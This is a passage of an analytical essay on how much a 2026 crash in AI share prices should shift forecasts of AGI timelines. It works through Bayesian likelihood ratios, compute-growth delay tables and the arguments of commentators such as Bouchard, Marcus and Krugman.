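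In a 2025 paper, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", partly because developers would invest more in better algorithms. That investment might help less in a crash, when developers could also be short of money for researchers.

### An illustrative calculation

Nobody knows how much more effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) AGI requires. Suppose it is 10,000 times as much as today. Let compute grow fivefold a year, at the top of the range of four to five that Whitfill and colleagues cite from the research group Epoch AI. Let efficiency grow threefold, a little below their own estimate of 3.5, which could be as low as about 2 or as high as 37. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and the time required is

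ln(10,000) / ln(5 × 3) = 9.21 / 2.71 = 3.4 years

The other rows of the table use the same formula with slower growth.

| Scenario | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years to AGI | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 5-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 | |
| Compute growth halves for two years | 2.5-fold, then 5-fold | 3-fold | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Compute growth halves for good | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 | 1.2 |
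| Efficiency growth also slows | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Proportional slowdown, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 6.8 | 3.4 |

In the chip example, spending had to halve and stay at that level to cut the yearly growth in compute from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold. The second row therefore describes a severe two-year slump in investment, and it delays AGI by only six months. Developers still make about three-quarters of their usual progress in each year of the slump, so they lose about three months per year.

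In the last row, compute's growth rate halves in the sense that Whitfill and colleagues use, so compute takes twice as long to double. Growth of 5-fold a year therefore falls to about 2.2-fold (√5), not 2.5-fold. Efficiency's growth rate also halves, so reaching AGI takes twice as long.

The delay depends heavily on how much compute developers need to find more efficient algorithms. If they can find them with the chips they already have, a lasting slowdown in compute growth delays AGI by 1.2 years. If efficiency growth falls to twofold a year because they can't run enough experiments, the delay almost doubles.

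### Does AI depend on investment more than earlier technologies did?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, guessed that a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might push back his estimate for transformative AI by a couple of years. He didn't say how much of this shift would be due to lost investment and how much to what the fall revealed about AI.

A reader of his blog replied that a crash could slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI has improved because compute and algorithms have improved exponentially, which required exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A crash could stop both. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone. In 2017, Apple had more than $250bn in cash and no good way to invest it, so a shortage of money wasn't holding its products back.

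Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought shares could crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers' revenues don't depend heavily on the economy. He admitted this had seemed more plausible when he first wrote, before companies borrowed so much to buy compute. He also pointed out that past investment had already determined much of the growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, by which time new advances might have attracted more money. This persuaded the reader that a downward spiral, in which weaker AI and lower investment reinforce each other, was less likely.

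JPMorgan's view that money raised in 2027 is for 2028 supports Todd's point about the lag, but suggests a lag of about one year rather than two. AI still differs from the internet after 2000, as the reader said. Internet use could keep growing on the fibre-optic cable that companies had already laid, but AI developers have so far needed more compute for each generation of models.

*How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* (Pretentious Penguin, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post from 21 November, raises a more extreme possibility, that investors might be unwilling to pay for the compute even if continued investment would produce superintelligent AI within one to five years. This could happen if the remaining work cost more than the richest developers could pay themselves, and if outside investors doubted either that it would succeed or that they would get to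 keep the profits. Even someone who expects the technology to work could reasonably have the second doubt.

Scarce capital would still be unlikely to delay such AI forever. Suppose that, in the illustrative calculation, AGI is one year away at the usual pace, so effective compute has to grow another fifteenfold. If compute stopped growing, efficiency gains of threefold a year would produce that growth in two and a half years. If efficiency grew only twofold a year, it would take almost four.

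### Two years or fifteen

The delay from a fall in investment also depends on when AGI would otherwise have arrived. The table assumes that a crash starts to affect compute after one year, since companies have already paid for much of the next year's construction. Compute growth then halves, as in the calculation above, until the slump ends.

| AGI expected in | What slows down | Two-year slump | Five-year slump | Permanent slump |
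|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Compute only | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 years | Compute and efficiency | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 15 years | Compute only | 6 months | 1.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 15 years | Compute and efficiency | 10 months | 2 years | 9.6 years |

For someone who expects AGI in two years, half the work is finished before the slump starts to slow progress, and AGI arrives before the slump has lasted two years, so it makes no difference how long investment stays low after that. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who in November expected AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, hold a view close to this one. They would have more reason to worry about the sudden failure of a leading developer than about a decade of low investment.

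For someone who expects AGI in fifteen years, the length of the slump matters most. A short slump would delay AGI by only a few months, because builders would have plenty of time to recover, but a long one would delay it by years. Investment in railways and telecoms took a decade or more to recover after their crashes.

However, the largest delays in the table are probably too long, because forecasters who expect AGI in fifteen years can't assume that today's investment boom will last until then. If the largest companies' $800bn of spending doubled every year, it would reach about $100tn after seven years, close to the output of the world economy. A forecaster who expects AGI in the 2040s must already expect growth in spending to slow sharply, and a crash would only bring that slowdown forward. They may also think that AGI needs a research breakthrough that more chips won't produce, in which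 case a fall in investment would delay it mainly by reducing the number of people looking for one.

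## How large should the update be?

The size of the update depends on the probability assigned to near AGI before the crash, the probability of a crash if AGI is near, and the probability of a crash if AGI is far off. Nobody knows any of these precisely, so the values used here are illustrative.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date. They think AI shares have a 35 per cent chance of crashing over a three-year period if AGI will arrive by that date, and a 50 per cent chance if it won't. Then the shares crash:

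likelihood ratio = 0.35/0.50 = 0.7

posterior odds = (0.30/0.70) × 0.7 = 0.30

posterior probability = 0.30/(1 + 0.30) ≈ 23 per cent

The forecaster should lower the estimate by seven points. A drop from 30 per cent to 10 would require a likelihood ratio of about 0.26, meaning a crash would have to be almost four times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near.

Small changes in the inputs matter. If the chance of a crash with AGI near were 45 per cent instead of 35, the estimate would drop only to 28 per cent, and if it were 25 per cent, the estimate would drop to 18. It would be hard to show which of 25, 35 and 45 per cent is the best figure for that chance. Past booms suggest that 35 per cent is too low. If the true chance were 75 per cent, the estimate couldn't drop below 24 per cent.

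The starting estimate matters too.

| Estimate before the crash | Ratio of 0.9 | Ratio of 0.7 | Ratio of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| 30% | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| 60% | 57% | 51% | 38% |
| 90% | 89% | 86% | 78% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about what a crash means and still disagree about AGI almost as much as before.

### The years without a crash

If the three years pass without a crash, the likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.50 = 1.3, and the estimate rises from 30 to 36 per cent. The overall chance of a crash is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 50 = 45.5 per cent. The two possible estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, average to the original 30 per cent, as Bayes's rule requires.

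The table spreads this rise over the boom, assuming that the risk of a crash is the same in each of the three years.

| Years without a crash | Estimate | Estimate if shares crash in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 22% |
| 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 2 | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | 36% | |

A crash in the third year lowers the estimate by nine points, from 34 to 25 per cent, which is only five points below the initial 30. A forecaster who stayed at 30 per cent through the two good years and then reacted to the crash would end up at 22, because they would have left out the evidence from the boom.

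### Splitting the crash by cause

A ratio of 0.7 is an average over all the reasons AI shares might crash. The table divides the same 35 and 50 per cent among three causes, assuming each crash has only one.

| Cause | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far off | Likelihood ratio | An estimate of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates or nervous investors | 19% | 20% | 0.95 | 29% |
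| Doubts about AI companies' future profits | 8% | 10% | 0.8 | 26% |
| Disappointing abilities | 8% | 20% | 0.4 | 15% |
| Any of these | 35% | 50% | 0.7 | 23% |

The overall ratio is the average of the three separate ratios, weighted by how often each cause produces a crash if AGI is far off. In that case, 40 per cent of crashes come from interest rates or nerves, 20 per cent from doubts about profits and 40 per cent from disappointing abilities:

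0.4 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7

The ratio for interest rates is slightly below 1 because fast-growing AI profits would help cushion share prices if AGI were near. The ratio for disappointing abilities is well above zero because developers can have a bad year and recover, as they did after GPT-5. Some causes, such as a new method that made AI much cheaper to train, would have a ratio above 1. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the estimate from 30 to 34 per cent.

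A forecaster who has looked into a crash but is still unsure of its cause can average the estimates in the last column, weighted by how likely they now think each cause is. A reasonable reading of autumn 2026 would be 60 per cent on interest rates and nerves, 35 per cent on doubts about profits and 5 per cent on disappointing abilities. Those weights give an average of 27 per cent, which makes the update less than half what it was before the forecaster looked into the cause.

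### After reading the test results

The ratio of 0.4 applies to someone who learns about the disappointing abilities only through the crash. Most forecasters would have seen the test results first. Suppose poor results have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and the crash that follows has a further ratio of 0.8, which multiply to 0.4. The results lower the estimate from 30 to 18 per cent, and the crash lowers it to 15. A forecaster who had already reacted to the results and then applied the full 0.4 to the crash would count the results twice and end up at 8 per cent.

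Test results can make much of the evidence from a crash redundant because they reflect a model's abilities more directly than its developer's share price does. The share price also depends on what customers decide to pay, how competitors react and what investors think will happen next.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast shows how little a forecast can depend on share prices. Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods alongside their main model. One extrapolates how good AI is at choosing which research to pursue, and another extrapolates how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work with AI. The other three use the share of research tasks AI has automated, the speed-up gained per point on an index of abilities, and a simple model of AI improving itself. None of the five uses share prices. The group concluded that AI was already speeding up progress as much as their scenario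 *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later.

Test results don't make all other evidence redundant, however. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers also withhold their best models for months. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The faster trend became clear only when METR included unreleased models. Even Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

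An investor with a source inside Anthropic might have known better, and share prices can in principle reflect such knowledge. But in this case they would have misled anyone who relied on them, because AI shares fell sharply on the day METR published its report. A forecaster without inside information should keep the ratio a little below 1 to allow for what investors may know, but has no reason to assume that they know much more about unreleased models than METR does.

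### Adding the delay

The calculation so far covers only what a crash reveals. To keep this separate from the delay a crash causes, the 35 and 50 per cent have to refer to when AGI would have arrived if investment had continued as planned. The forecaster can then work out how much of the 23 per cent the lost investment would push past the cut-off date.

Suppose the cut-off is five years away and the 23 per cent probability is spread evenly over those years, at 4.6 points a year. A severe two-year slump in investment might delay AGI by six months, which would push 2.3 points past the cut-off. If one crash in three leads to such a slump, the expected loss is 0.8 points and the final estimate is about 22 per cent, so nearly all of the update comes from the evidence rather than from the delay.

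The delay matters more for distant dates. If the cut-off is fifteen years away and a slump permanently halves the growth of compute after the first year, about a quarter of the arrivals expected before the cut-off fall after it, which lowers the estimate from 23 to about 18 per cent. This applies only if the slump is permanent and the forecaster had expected the boom to continue for fifteen years.

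The original 30 per cent may already include some of this delay. A forecaster who already assumed a 15 per cent chance of a slump and now puts it at 33 per cent should subtract only the effect of the extra 18 points. In the five-year example, that is 0.4 points instead of 0.8.

### Bouchard's argument that AI would have failed an easy test

Some people think a crash should change timelines far more than this. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who doubts that AGI is near, asked in 2025 whether people who expected it soon would change their minds if the AI bubble burst. Bouchard thought they should, for reasons that amount to three premises:

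1. Investors value AI companies as makers of fairly ordinary products, such as tools for spreadsheets, shopping and customer service. They don't take AGI into account.
2. AI that was close to AGI would easily be useful enough to justify those valuations.
3. A crash would show that AI isn't even that useful.

Bouchard argues that a crash would be strong evidence against near-term AGI even though a boom is only weak evidence for it, and uses chess as an analogy. A computer that can't play chess competently is clearly nowhere near AGI, but one that can may still be decades away, as Deep Blue was in 1996.

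The first premise was roughly right when Bouchard wrote, because ordinary growth could explain most of what investors paid for AI companies. But AI now has to achieve more to justify their valuations. By November 2026, Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic depended on AI displacing well-paid office workers. AI could fall well short of that and still be far more useful than a customer-service chatbot.

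The second premise is plausible, but customers can be slow to benefit from AI, and they can't buy the newest models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, if the gains are even partly real, the benefits customers get from AI today come from models that developers have already surpassed.

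The third premise is the weakest, because AI can be useful without justifying a company's valuation. To justify its offer price of about $1.5tn, Anthropic needed nearly $1tn in annual revenue by 2036. If investors came to expect half as much revenue, and nothing else changed, its value would also halve. Revenue would still have to grow by 22 per cent a year for ten years, from $68bn to $500bn, which would presumably happen only if customers found the product useful.

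Bouchard's comparison with chess is consistent with Bayes's rule, but only if failure is rare. Suppose AI that is close to AGI always passes a test, and other AI passes four times in five. Failing the test rules out near AGI, while passing raises the estimate from 30 per cent to just 35. A crash can't be strong evidence in this way for someone who was already expecting it. Bouchard was 85 to 95 per cent sure that AI was in a bubble, and thought it would probably burst within about three years. If a forecaster with an estimate of 30 per cent had put the chance of a crash at 90 per cent, the crash couldn't lower that estimate below 22 per cent, even if a market without a crash would have made AGI certain:

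(0.30 − 0.10 × 1)/0.90 ≈ 22 per cent

It is more realistic to assume that the estimate would have risen to 50 per cent without a crash. The crash would then lower it only to 28 per cent. Bouchard gives near-term AGI a much smaller chance than 30 per cent to begin with, so the crash should barely change Bouchard's view, though it should change the minds of people who thought a crash was unlikely.

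Bouchard also gives reasons to doubt near-term AGI that don't depend on share prices, and forecasters can check them directly. One is that each tenfold increase in compute brings less improvement than the last. Test results don't yet show a slowdown. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. But higher scores don't prove that AI is useful at work, which was Bouchard's main concern.

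The argument would be much stronger if it started from a fall in AI use instead of a fall in share prices. If companies had tried the best models at low prices and given up on them, AI really would have failed an easy test.

### Marcus's argument from reliability

Gary Marcus argues that large language models lack world models, or stable internal representations of how things work. He says AI can't be reliable without them, and that unreliability limits profits. He predicted that the boom would unwind once investors understood that these problems were built into the technology. If he is right, a crash means investors have noticed a technical obstacle to AGI as well as to profits.

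But someone who sees only the crash has to reason backwards through this chain, and other causes can also produce a crash. With the illustrative numbers in the table of causes, disappointing abilities account for 16.4 of the 45.5 percentage points of crash probability, so the chance that they caused a given crash is 36 per cent. This figure already assumes that they cause two-fifths of all crashes when AGI is far off.

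Marcus himself blames several other things for the crash of 2026. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), written on 13 November, mentions unreliability, companies' poor returns from AI, price wars, the cost of training, the midterm elections, the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive and the risk that Nvidia will stop financing its customers. *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), written three days later, names two main problems: Nvidia could no longer finance the industry, and no developer has a technical advantage its rivals can't copy. These two problems threaten profits, but they aren't evidence that AI's abilities fall short.

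The link between reliability and revenue has also been weaker than Marcus expected. Lichtenberg reports that in August 2025 Marcus roughly estimated the whole sector's revenue at $25bn a year and thought this far too little for the sums invested. A year later, Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $68bn. Marcus can reply that he was talking about profits, and that Anthropic has had only one profitable quarter, helped by what he calls heavy subsidies from Elon Musk. But companies were evidently willing to pay a great deal for models he considers unreliable, and a lack of profit may reflect competition and the cost of chips more than what the models can do.

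He has also conceded that AI may be improving, but said it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This is a claim about investors' returns, and someone who expects AGI in 2032 could accept it.

Forecasters can test the claim about reliability without looking at share prices, by measuring how often models fail at long tasks and whether that rate is falling. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't clearly support either side. Claude helped to write it, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But someone who agrees with Marcus could attribute the reliability to the software that checked every step.

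Marcus first warned in August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud, and he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Anyone who counts the crash in favour of his theory should also count three years of rising prices against it.

### Is a crash only about financing?

Other commentators think the crash is weak evidence about the technology. Jared Bernstein, in *AI Bubble Update*, expects AI to bring transformational economic benefits but still thinks there was a bubble. He argues that investors also overbuilt railways and electricity, and that spending by AI developers and cloud companies now far exceeds expected revenue. Mint's *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026) considers it plausible that only a "mini-bubble" in chips and data centres has burst, though it warns that lower share prices could still reduce investment. In NHPR's *The AI boom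 had a really bad week* (2026), the fund manager Hank Smith says the largest technology companies are unlikely to go out of business the way many dot-com companies did, but he is less sure they will earn the returns investors hope for.

In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman explains why good technology may not be enough to make AI companies' shares valuable. AI would first have to raise profits, either by making the economy grow faster or by shifting income from workers to owners. The leading AI companies would then have to capture those profits. Suppose the shares are worthless unless both steps happen, and investors give each an 80 per cent chance, for a combined chance of 64 per cent. If investors lower only the chance of capturing the profits, from 80 to 60 per cent, the combined chance drops to 48 per cent and the shares lose a quarter of their value, even though investors are as confident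 as before that AI will transform the economy.

The shares would lose exactly as much if investors instead lowered the chance that AI will raise profits at all. Krugman notes that American productivity growth is only slightly above its 20-year average, which is a reason to doubt the first step as well. But forecasters could see those figures before the crash, so the fall in share prices is no reason to count them again.

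A financing problem can also be a problem with AI, since Bernstein's gap between spending and revenue could mean that companies spent too much or that customers bought too little. A financing explanation for a crash therefore supports a ratio close to 1 only if demand for AI is still growing. Demand was still growing in autumn 2026, but it may not be in the next crash.

### Who should update more?

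Forecasters who used the boom as evidence for short timelines should update most. Someone who argued in 2025 that companies wouldn't invest hundreds of billions of dollars unless AGI was close should count a large cut in investment as evidence that it is further away. Until companies make such a cut, though, the original evidence remains.

Revenue is a more common input. When the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in April, it mentioned Claude Code's revenue alongside test results. By August, it was combining three methods in a weighted average, one of them based on revenue. Suppose a forecaster gives the revenue method a 20 per cent weight, and slower sales lower that method's probability of near AGI from 60 to 30 per cent. The overall estimate then drops by six percentage points, about as much as in the worked example.

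Someone who relied on revenue alone would have to change their timeline far more. Suppose they expect AGI when one developer's revenue reaches $10tn a year, a milestone chosen only for illustration. Starting from Anthropic's $68bn, revenue would get there in 2.2 years if it grew tenfold each year, but in 4.5 years if it only tripled. This forecaster would have to move the date back by more than two years, even though tripling every year would still be extraordinary for a company of that size.

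A forecaster who relies on how much AI speeds up programmers has less reason to react to a crash. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading AI companies twice as fast. He expected the gain (the speed-up minus 1) to double every five months, and thought full automation of coding would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. A fall in Nvidia's share price doesn't change this calculation. If a lack of compute later stretched the doubling time to seven months, the estimate would become 30 months, but the forecaster would learn of the slowdown from data on programmers' speed.

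People with little direct knowledge of AI should also react more strongly than experts. They haven't used the information that would screen off the crash, so something like the full ratio of 0.7 may be right for them. But instead of relying on share prices, they can read test results or follow forecasters who do, and in November several of those forecasters were moving their dates earlier. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano also came to expect very rapid progress soon. Someone who lowered their estimate because of the crash and ignored these forecasts would be giving more weight to the less direct evidence. Still, the forecasts should not be treated as fully independent, because several of the forecasters were reacting to the same METR report.

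### What would justify a large update

A large update here means a likelihood ratio of 0.5 or lower, or a delay of a year or more. A ratio of 0.5 lowers a 30 per cent estimate to 18 per cent. The thresholds in the table are judgments about what would be surprising if AGI were near.

| What to watch | Recent level | Threshold for a large update |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of abilities | Rising by 14 points a year | A rise of less than 6 points in 12 months |
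| METR's time horizon | Doubling about every four months, on Kokotajlo's April estimate | Less than one doubling in 12 months, on tests hard enough for the best models |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times its earlier rate | 1.2 times or less in a later investigation with similar access |
| Demand across all leading developers | Growing | Total use and revenue both fall for two quarters in a row, despite lower prices and spare compute |
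| Developers' own targets | OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 | At least two leading developers postpone such targets by two years or more for technical reasons |
| Spending on chips and data centres | Forecast to rise in 2027 | Spending halves and stays there for more than two years |

The threshold for Epoch AI's index is the rate at which models improved before reasoning models appeared. The comparison needs a full year because the scores are too uncertain for one disappointing release to show that progress has slowed. The 90 per cent confidence interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is about five points wide, while the best score normally rises by only 3.5 points in three months.

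The demand threshold includes lower prices and spare compute because a price war or chip shortage can reduce revenue even when customers want more AI. The last row measures a delay, not evidence about the technology.

These observations would often occur together, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply their ratios as if they were independent. If Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both slowed, they would mostly be measuring the same slowdown. Applying a ratio of 0.5 twice would lower the estimate from 30 to 10 per cent, which is too much.

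The list does not include a fall in share prices, however large. According to Mint, Cisco, which makes internet equipment, lost 52 per cent of its value between its 2000 peak and the end of that year, then halved again within three months. Its shares did not return to that peak until December 2025, although most of the world went online in the meantime.

Forecasters should also update slightly when nothing on the list happens. Suppose the chance of crossing at least one of the evidential thresholds in a given year is 5 per cent if AGI is near and 15 per cent if it is far off. A year in which none is crossed then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 in favour of AGI being near, which raises a 30 per cent estimate of that probability to 32 per cent.
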